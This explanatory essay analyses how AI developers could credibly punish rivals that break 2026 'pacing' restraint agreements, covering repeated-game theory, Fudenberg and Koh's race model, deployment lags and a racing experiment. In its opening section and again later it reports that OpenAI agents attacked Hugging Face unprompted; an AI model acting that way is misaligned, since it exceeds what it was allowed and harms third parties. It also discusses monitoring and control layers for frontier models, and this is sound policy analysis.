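# Credible punishments for AI developers that break restraint agreements

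## What AI developers have promised and what a punishment must do

A restraint agreement is an understanding among AI developers, written or tacit, to slow, limit or delay some of their work. Calls for a pause go back at least to 2023. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, began to propose such agreements. So far, no court or regulator enforces any of them. Whether such an agreement holds therefore depends on what the other developers would do to a company that broke it, and on whether that company believes they would do it.

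The developers mostly speak of *pacing*, by which they mean advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up with. *Racing* means advancing them as fast as possible, even if safety work falls behind. A company *defects* when it breaks a restraint agreement, openly or in secret. A *punishment* is any response to the defection that leaves the company worse off than if it had complied.

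### The pledges of 2026

The word "pacing" spread with "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signers urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 employee signers and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives and wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. However, the statement gives companies nothing to breach, because employees cannot bind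 their employers and the text only requests tools.

A promise with some content came on 12 September from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about that summer AI had been speeding up the construction of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. Amodei did not propose to halt training. The plan has three steps:

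1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access of the kind an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess whether its models and its training methods are sound.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
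3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally, and called on governments to make its rivals do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. For the third step, Amodei described a range of possible treaties, from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and one of the hardest would set a "speed limit" on models that can improve themselves.

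Only the second step is a restraint agreement among developers, and no company can take it alone. Amodei conceded that some forms of it are legally difficult and will need government support. The evaluators in the first step would make a breach easier to find, and Amodei considers them key to verifying any pacing commitment. But the duties on his list are to verify, report and assess, so whoever reads a bad report must decide how to respond.

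Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would use them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, endorsed Amodei's call as well. Both men publicly endorsed a direction. Altman went further by matching a specific commitment, but that commitment covers who may watch a company at work and does not limit how fast the company works.

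Two and a half weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, in training and in use, and keep them from breaking into outside systems. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator is to check it again. A committee of independent directors is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they identify. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update standards, and acknowledged that it might make sense over time to turn these steps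 into law, according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026).

None of the accord's four layers slows AI development, so a company could honor all of them and still race. Each company also picks its own auditor, which reports to that company's board. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The accord contains no penalty for a breach, no procedure for establishing that one has occurred, and no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

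In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals for limits that the industry had discussed, according to The Information. Its article, *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, expected the company to discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits with a shared yardstick, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score means a better model.

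A week later, on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes the two principles. Developers should agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer should pass each threshold only after showing that it has adequate safeguards. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. They did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen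 to a company that passed it in violation of the agreement.

A limit tied to a single score would also make punishment harder, because a developer might find ways to make its models more capable without raising the score much. If a company violates the spirit of the limit while its score stays within it, its rivals will argue about whether it has defected and will struggle to agree on punishing it.

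### Why a promise without a court needs a punishment

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, because many of them thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but none could risk slowing down alone. An example with two firms, A and B, shows the difficulty precisely. In each period, such as the months between model generations, each firm either restrains itself or races. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

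| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are invented, but their order matches what the developers describe. Both firms do better when both hold back (4 each) than when both race (1 each). A firm that races alone does best, with 6, because it gains a lead. The other firm gets 0.

Suppose the firms meet only once. If B restrains, A gets 6 by racing and 4 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A either way, and because the payoffs are symmetric, it is better for B too. Both therefore race, and each gets 1. Promising beforehand to restrain doesn't change these payoffs. A court that imposed a fine of 3 for any breach would reduce the payoff from racing alone from 6 to 3, which is less than the 4 from complying, and the payoff from racing against a racer from 1 to −2,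 which is less than the 0 from restraining. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the other firm did. Without a court, the other firm has to impose the penalty later.

Some people doubt that the table describes the industry. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on technology, answered Amodei's essay by saying that companies which find their own models frightening need nobody's permission to slow down. He argued that slowing down is good business, since a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack faces huge liability and customers already avoid models that behave erratically. In the table, this would put the lone racer's payoff below 4 instead of at 6. If he is right, restraint needs neither an agreement nor punishment. But OpenAI has testified that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Both Sacks and OpenAI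 have an interest in what they say. Safety advocates have pointed out that liability law applies only after the damage is done. Customers also can't shun a model that a company keeps for its own research. Sacks therefore seems right about some releases and wrong about much of the work that a restraint agreement would cover.

Where the table does apply, firms can still sustain restraint because they meet again. How much this helps depends on the *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a firm puts on next period's payoff relative to today's. A payoff of 4 is worth 4δ today if it comes next period, 4δ² if it comes the period after, and so on.

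Now let both firms follow a strategy that game theorists call *grim trigger*: cooperate until anyone defects, and never again afterwards. A firm that complies gets 4 in every period, which is worth

4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4 / (1 − δ).

A firm that defects gets 6 today. From the next period on both firms race, so it gets 1 each time, and the whole stream is worth

6 + δ + δ² + … = 6 + δ / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. The comparison is easier to read as a gain set against a loss. By defecting the firm gains 6 − 4 = 2 today. It loses 4 − 1 = 3 in each later period. Deterrence requires that today's gain not exceed the discounted future loss:

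2 ≤ 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + … = 3δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying out gives 2 − 2δ ≤ 3δ, so δ must be at least 0.4. At a discount factor of 0.5, the future loss is worth 3 and the firm keeps its word. At 0.3, the loss is worth only about 1.3, so the firm breaks the agreement for the gain of 2.

For any payoffs of this kind, the lowest discount factor at which permanent racing deters is the one-time gain divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per period. If racing alone brought 16 instead of 6, because the leader could capture most of the market, the gain would be 12 and the threshold would rise to 12/15, or 0.8. Firms therefore have to be more patient when racing alone brings a larger payoff.

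δ measures more than impatience. A firm also gives little weight to the next period if it thinks the contest may be over by then. Suppose a firm would value next period's payoff at 0.95 of today's if it were sure to still be competing, but sees a 60 percent chance that the current period will decide the contest. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, just under the threshold, so the threat of endless racing no longer deters it. The July signers wrote that the leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research. A company that expects this automation to give the first mover a lasting lead has reason to treat the current period as the last one that counts.

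The calculation also assumes that B notices the defection after one period and can still do something about it. Embedded evaluators are one way to ensure that B notices that soon.

### Credible threats

The calculations so far assume that B will carry out its threat, but it might not. B could threaten something harsher than racing, such as a campaign of mutual obstruction that would give each firm a payoff of −5 in every period. If A believed this threat, it would deter A far better than the threat of racing. Once A has defected, however, B would get −5 from the campaign and 1 from racing alongside A. B will therefore back down unless it would lose something further by doing so, and A can work this out in advance. A *credible threat* is one that the punisher would want to carry out once the defection has happened, so the obstruction campaign, as described, is not credible.

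Game theorists include this requirement in the definition of a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing after any history of play, including one with a defection. Grim trigger satisfies it in the example when δ is at least 0.4. If nobody has defected, a firm that departs gains 2 but loses at least as much later, as the derivation showed. If somebody has defected, each firm expects the other to race for good, so it would get 0 by holding back alone and 1 by racing. The threat to race is therefore credible in the strict sense.

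The same game has a second subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both firms race from the first day whatever happens. If each expects the other to race, neither can do better by holding back. Patience makes restraint possible, but the firms must also expect it of each other. Even an agreement without a penalty clause can help, by defining what counts as restraint and as a breach, so that each firm knows when the others will regard the deal as broken. The White House accord does little of this because it sets no pace that a company could exceed. OpenAI's thresholds would do more if the developers agreed on where to put them.

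### Three tests for a punishment

Developers could respond to a defector in ways other than racing, such as shutting it out of shared safety work, exposing it publicly, or giving a government their evidence and asking for regulation. The example gives three tests that apply to all of these responses.

*The punishment must hurt the defector enough.* The loss it inflicts, discounted for delay and for the chance that it never comes, must be at least as large as what the defector gains by racing alone. In the example, a public scandal that reduced the defector's payoff by 1 in a single later period would be unpleasant, but the defector would still be well ahead.

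*The punishers must want to carry out the punishment.* They decide after the defection, when the harm is already done, by comparing how they would fare if they punished with how they would fare if they let the matter go. In a group of three or more, each may also hope that another will take on the burden. A company has a further reason not to join a collective punishment if it expects to be taken to court for it, and the pacing statements have already drawn an antitrust suit.

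*The punishment must survive an offer to start over.* Suppose A has defected and both firms are about to race forever, with a discount factor of 0.5. Racing forever is worth 2 to each firm. A proposes that they forget the episode and return to restraint, which is worth 8 to each, so B gains 6 by accepting. Subgame perfection does not rule this out, because it requires only that neither firm gain by departing alone, and here they would depart together. If A expects B to accept, it can defect and collect 6 today and 4 in every later period, which is better than keeping its word. Economists call a punishment *renegotiation-proof* when the parties would not all prefer to cancel it once it is due. In this example, grim trigger passes the first two tests but fails this one.

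## The threat to start racing again

If one developer breaks a restraint agreement, the others can drop their own restraint. They need no joint decision or government help, and antitrust law does not forbid a company to compete harder. This is the simplest punishment available and the one economists have studied longest.

### Reverting to ordinary competition

In 1971 the economist James Friedman showed how firms that compete repeatedly can keep prices high without an enforceable contract. They settle on an outcome that pays each of them more than ordinary competition would, and they protect it with grim trigger, under which any cheating leads to a permanent return to ordinary competition. This threat is credible because ordinary competition is already an equilibrium. If the firms are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that pays each of them more than ordinary competition does.

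The threat to return to competition can deter cheating even when the punishment is mild. In a simple example, two identical firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls steadily as total output rises. Each earns 72 units of profit per period if they share the monopoly output and 64 if they compete. A firm that cheats while its partner keeps to the deal earns 81 for one period. If competition then resumes permanently, the cheater gains 9 once and loses 8, or 11 percent of its profit under the deal, in every later period. The threat therefore deters firms patient enough to have a discount factor of at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

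An AI race differs from a cartel in two ways that affect this threat. First, cartel members that resume competing lose only money, but AI developers that resume racing also bring back the danger that made them slow down, and a developer that fears this danger may hesitate to punish a cheater. Second, a developer that gains a lead this month still has it next month, whereas a cheating cartel member has to win its extra sales again each period.

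### A race with a shared disaster

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, built both features into a model with two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so it never falls. The more capable firm sets the *capability frontier*. A *safety threshold*, which stands for the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Firms that race will outrun the threshold. Pacing means developing at speed g to stay level with it.

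A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. It then happens at a rate λ, called the *hazard*, which means that the probability of a disaster in a short time dt is about λ × dt. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

Until then, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where α sets how fast its own progress raises its profit and β sets how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. Firms discount future profits at rate r, development itself costs nothing, and each firm always sees how capable the other is.

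The arithmetic is simple if the hazard has the same value everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and then keep to constant speeds a₁ and a₂. Per unit of its initial profit, the first firm's future is worth

1 / (r − αa₁ + βa₂ + λ),

where λ drops out if neither firm goes above the threshold. The hazard works like extra discounting, because a profit that a disaster may wipe out is worth less.

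Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. If both firms pace, each gets 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.5) = 0.400. If both race, each gets 1 / (3 − 2 + 1 + 0.9) = 0.345, about 14 percent less.

If one unit of time is ten years, firms discount at 30 percent a year, a racing firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 percent a year, its rival's racing lowers them by 10 percent a year, and the hazard above the threshold is 9 percent a year. The table shows a firm's value at this hazard, a lower one and a higher one.

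| Hazard λ | Both pace | Both race | Firm races, rival keeps pacing | Firm keeps pacing, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.9, the firms face the same dilemma as in the two-firm example with payoffs of 4, 6, 1 and 0. A firm that races while its rival keeps pacing gets 0.417, more than the 0.400 it would get by keeping its word. If the rival responds by racing, the defector gets only 0.345. The rival has good reason to respond this way, because it would also get 0.345 by racing but only 0.256 by continuing to pace. The rival's restraint would no longer keep anyone safe, since the defector now sets the frontier.

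### When the threat works

Fudenberg and Koh's Theorem 1 divides all cases into three regions by the size of the hazard. The boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.5 and 1.0 in the example. At each boundary, the hazard equals what a firm gains by speeding up.

*Pacing cannot last if the hazard is below 0.5.* When both firms race, each develops faster by 1 − g = 0.5. This adds 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 to the growth rate of each firm's profits, which is more than the hazard subtracts. Both firms then prefer racing together to pacing together, so the threat to race does not deter either of them.

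*Between 0.5 and 1.0, the firms may pace or race.* A firm that speeds up alone adds 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 to its growth rate, because its rival makes no extra progress to offset the gain. Each firm would therefore like to race alone, but neither wants both to race. As in the earlier two-firm example, pacing and racing are both equilibria.

*Above 1.0, pacing needs no threat.* A firm that breaks away loses more to the hazard than it gains in growth, even if its rival never responds. In the last row of the table, racing alone is worth 0.370 and pacing 0.400. The threat to race forever is also not credible here. If one firm is ahead and level with the threshold, it does better by pacing for a while than by continuing to race, because its pause keeps the frontier safe. Neither firm can therefore count on the other to race no matter what.

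If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the same boundaries apply to an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. Fudenberg and Koh compute such a case with the same α, β, r and g and an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm is at the threshold, and its rival is slightly behind and will race whatever the leader does. The leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety. In the middle region, then, a leader's willingness to pace isn't enough to ensure safety, and a developer that expects its rivals to race has no profit motive to slow down first.

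The boundaries rise in proportion to α and β. If capability affected profits five times as strongly, racing would have to be five times as dangerous before the threat could sustain restraint. A new product that makes AI more profitable can therefore weaken an agreement even if nothing else changes. Faster safety research lowers the boundaries, because firms give up less by holding back when the threshold they must wait for moves faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard of 0.9 is high enough for pacing to hold without any threat.

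### Why a harsher race is not available

Theorem 1 covers strategies that depend only on the present state of the race. Proposition 3 also lets firms remember who broke the agreement, and it allows more general profit functions that may differ between firms. It applies when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, where α is now the smallest proportional gain in profit that a firm gets from its own progress. Under this condition, firms that start level with each other and with the threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if, at every capability level they pass through, pacing pays each firm at least as much as mutual racing. Grim trigger, which punishes any violation with permanent racing, is enough to sustain it.

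The proof takes three steps.

1. A firm can always guarantee itself the value of mutual racing by racing, because its rival cannot go faster than full speed. No equilibrium can therefore pay a firm less than that. If pacing pays less, the firm will leave.
2. Mutual racing is itself an equilibrium when the hazard is below the ceiling. Suppose a firm considers ending up one unit of capability behind where racing would take it. In the example this costs 2 in the logarithm of its profit. It delays the frontier by at most 1 / (1 − g) = 2 units of time, which saves at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 in accumulated hazard. The cost is larger than the saving, so the firm races.
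3. Mutual racing thus pays each firm the least that any equilibrium can pay it. A defector that expects it can gain nothing by leaving a pacing agreement that is worth more.

Mutual racing is therefore the harshest credible punishment that firms can build out of development speeds alone. In the example, it is mild. At a hazard of 1.0, the highest at which the threat is credible, racing is worth 0.333, so a defector never loses more than a sixth of the value of pacing. This small loss is enough to deter defection because the defector gains nothing before the punishment begins. Its rival sees the departure and responds at once, so the defector has no period like the one in Friedman's cartel when the cheater earns 81. The immediate response is also why the boundaries do not depend on the discount rate when the hazard is constant. But Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing becomes harder to sustain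 when rivals learn of a new model only after a delay.

With the profit function used in the example, the firms do not need to threaten to race forever. Pacing is also an equilibrium in Theorem 1, where firms do not hold past racing against each other. There, a firm that has fallen behind races until it has caught up, and both then pause until the safety threshold reaches them, unless they have gone too far above it. This temporary response deters under the same condition as grim trigger. If developers can see each other's progress promptly, a promise to match any advance may therefore deter as well as a promise never to cooperate again, and it is much less destructive.

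The firms' losses greatly understate how destructive permanent racing would be. At a hazard of 0.9 per decade, the probability of disaster within the first decade of racing is 1 − exp(−0.9), or 59 percent, compared with zero under pacing. The firms lose only 14 percent of their value because they discount heavily and because racing makes their profits grow faster while it lasts. People outside the firms bear the same danger and receive none of these profits. They would want the threat to deter violations, but they would not want anyone to carry it out. The firms might also prefer to call off the race by mutual consent.

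### Where the assumptions matter

*The model has only two firms.* Suppose that a third developer stays outside the agreement and races. It sets the frontier, so the hazard exists whatever the two members do, and pacing would only make them fall behind. Their threats to race cannot deter each other, because the danger is already there. An agreement therefore has to include every developer that could reach the frontier, or else keep the others well behind it. Larger groups also cannot aim a race at one company. If one of five members defects and the other four start racing, each of the four harms the other three as much as it harms the defector.

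In the worked example, both firms have the same profits. Proposition 3 allows for different profits, and the agreement then fails if either firm prefers the race. Suppose one firm has loyal customers, so that its rival's progress lowers its profit by 0.1 per unit of capability instead of 1. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.05) = 0.488 to this firm and mutual racing is worth 1 / (3 − 2 + 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.500. It will race, although mutual racing would leave its rival 14 percent worse off than pacing. The threat works on companies that rivals can hurt, which may not include a dominant developer. Both firms in the model also have the same top speed and starting point. A developer with far more computing power could leave a slower rival behind even after the rival began to retaliate.

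*A disaster costs the firms only their profits.* Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to society. This holds if both firms do, because each then behaves as though the hazard were higher. But if only one does, the threat can weaken. A developer that cares deeply about catastrophe may refuse to add to the danger by racing, and a rival that cares only about profit will know this. In the example, the rival would then expect 0.417 from defecting instead of 0.345. To deter defection, the more worried developer may need a response that doesn't make its own models more dangerous.

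### What developers do when rivals press ahead

The model derives the punishers' behavior from their profits. The developers' own safety policies also give some evidence of how they would behave. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, allows it to lower the safeguards it requires in an area such as cybersecurity or biology if another developer releases a system that is highly capable in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

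Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. It would be a weak deterrent. It loosens safeguards but does not speed up development, and OpenAI promises to remain more careful than its rival, so a reckless rival would keep most of its advantage. The clause does show that a leading developer had planned for its standards to depend on what others do. It may not last in this form. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

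Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped a commitment from its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023. The company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. One executive justified the change in an interview with TIME, cited by Semafor, by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

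In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company described a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also made three commitments that depend on competitors:

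- If Anthropic clearly leads in highly capable models, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protection and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

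In game-theoretic terms, Anthropic replaced unconditional restraint with conditional restraint. There is a good argument for this, because a firm that restrains itself only if its rivals do gives them a reason to join in. If it would pause whatever they did, they could race alone, which has the highest payoff in the table when the hazard is 0.9.

Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected others to race, before any of them had forced the choice. It wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. A threat deters rivals only if they can avoid the punishment by behaving well, and a developer that acts on forecasts may loosen its restraint even when its rivals have kept theirs. Anthropic also expected to often lack the information to tell whether one of its three scenarios applied. Its commitments to delay require clear or strong evidence,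 so the company is free to go ahead when in doubt, and it would treat a careful rival that cannot prove its care the same as a careless one.

However, the new policy does not oblige Anthropic to race. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The change may have reduced trust in the company. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. This makes its later promises harder to rely on, including promises to cooperate with developers that hold back.

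In August 2026, OpenAI paused certain frontier training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The logic of racing alone would not predict this, since no agreement required OpenAI's rivals to slow down too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added that, on preliminary evidence, its upcoming model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. New monitoring added about 20 percent to OpenAI's computing costs, according to Constantin. The episode resembles the model's third region, where the danger to a firm is large enough that it slows down whatever its rivals do. But OpenAI was responding to risks that had already embarrassed it and exposed it to liability. Developers may be slower to hold back when the danger is less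 visible or falls mostly on others.

### An experiment with racing pairs

Company policies are few, and companies write them partly for the public. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a simple race with real money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous competitor.

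In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both played Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental currency for the round, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

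Unsafe development carried a private risk, because a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Races averaged nine rounds, so two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect slightly more, about 61 units each, at a maximum risk of 10 percent, but only 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent.

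Participants still raced often. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. The data did not support either of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made in advance: that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general taste for risk would predict their choices.

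The clearest result of a search for other patterns was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high as after a Safe move, allowing for the participant's own last move and position in the race. This would raise a 45 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 66 percent. In the preregistered type of analysis, the ratio was only about 1.3 for participants who had just played Safe themselves, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

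The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more Unsafe play when both players had just chosen Safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. In a simpler version, the estimate had the opposite sign. The paper also cautions that each move depends on the whole history of the race, so none of these associations shows that one move caused the next.

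The experiment moderately supports the idea that people answer racing with racing, even when doing so is expensive. It is less informative about punishment. The players had made no agreement and could not talk, so an Unsafe reply did not punish a broken promise. A single Unsafe move was also enough to beat an opponent who always played Safe, so players had a strong reason to match it just to keep a chance at the prize. Each setback harmed only one player, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Frontier developers also have boards, lawyers and months to decide, while participants had two minutes per move.

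For deterrence, it may not matter whether a rival races out of anger or fear of losing, as long as the would-be defector expects it to race. The motive matters more when developers misread each other. A company that races because it fears falling behind will also race if it believes a false rumor that a competitor has broken the agreement, and its competitors will then see a real defection.

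## Whether a response can come in time

In the model of racing firms, each firm always sees how capable the other is, so a cheater gets no head start and even a mild punishment deters it. Real developers train and use AI models internally before releasing them, so rivals may learn of a breach only at release. By then the cheater may have a lead that they cannot undo.

### A head start that lasts

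Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model as a *deployment lag*, L, the time between a firm building a model internally and its rivals being able to see what the model can do. Each firm knows its own progress immediately but sees its rival's only after L. A new model earns profit and creates danger only once the firm deploys it. Both firms start by pacing. If a firm sees anything inconsistent with its rival pacing too, it races from then on.

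Suppose one firm secretly starts racing at a top speed of 1 while its rival keeps developing at speed g. If the rival takes time L to find out, the defector is ahead by L(1 − g) by then. Both firms then race at the same top speed, so the gap never closes.

The earlier example shows what this is worth. It had a discount rate of 3, an own-capability effect of 2, a rival effect of 1, a safety speed of 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9. Start counting when the defector's first faster model reaches the market. For a time L, the defector's deployed models pull away from a rival whose deployed models still keep to the agreed pace. The effective discount rate in this phase is 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. After that the rival's faster models arrive too, and the rate rises to 3 − 2 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.9, but the lead multiplies the defector's profits by exp(0.5L). Per unit of initial profit, cheating is therefore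 worth

B(L) = (1 − exp(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + exp(0.5L) × exp(−2.9L) / 2.9 = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × exp(−2.4L).

Pacing is worth 0.400. If the rival responds with no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as mutual racing. With a very long lag, it approaches 0.417, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. Cheating is worth 0.395 at a lag of 0.5, so the firm keeps its word, but 0.410 at a lag of 1, so the firm breaks it. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing holds only up to that lag.

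Proposition 4 covers the other cases. If the hazard is too low for pacing to be worth more than racing, no lag is short enough. If it is so high that a firm would pace whatever its rival did, any lag will do. Between these boundaries, the longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard. The formula gives these values for the example:

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
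|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any |

Developers that see only a little more danger than the minimum would thus need to watch each other almost continuously.

The faster AI changes the developers' fortunes, the sooner a response has to come. The example's units of time are arbitrary. If one unit is ten years, as assumed earlier, the limit of 0.61 on the lag is about six years, and hardly any developer could hide its progress for that long. If one unit is one year, profits and dangers change ten times as fast, and the limit is about seven months.

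The model probably understates the value of secrecy, because in it a hidden AI system earns its owner nothing until release and does not raise the owner's maximum development speed. A real company could use a hidden system to help research the next one, and so end the lag both ahead of its rival and developing faster.

### A pause with a clock

The *response window* is the time between detecting a defection and the point at which no response can undo its advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how this window changes during a long pause. In its model, two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Gan instead measures the window from the start of a secret advance and subtracts the time the other side needs to restart, so a breach must be detected within this period for a response to matter.

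The follower starts six months behind. If the leader stood still, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. So if the leader can restart instantly, there are initially 12 months to detect cheating by the follower.

Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. The payoffs rank in the same order as in the two-firm example, so both would race without monitoring.

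Gan holds that the wronged country's threat to restart is credible when the strategic position it would recover is worth more than the added spending and danger of racing. In the example, control over the outcome is worth 4, a contested race gives each country half of it, and the world survives such a race with a probability of 60 percent. Restarting therefore recovers 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2. It requires 0.6 in extra development spending. It also raises the probability of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent, which lowers the expected value of survival by 0.2 because each country values survival, apart from control, at 1. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined loss of 0.8, so the threat is credible.

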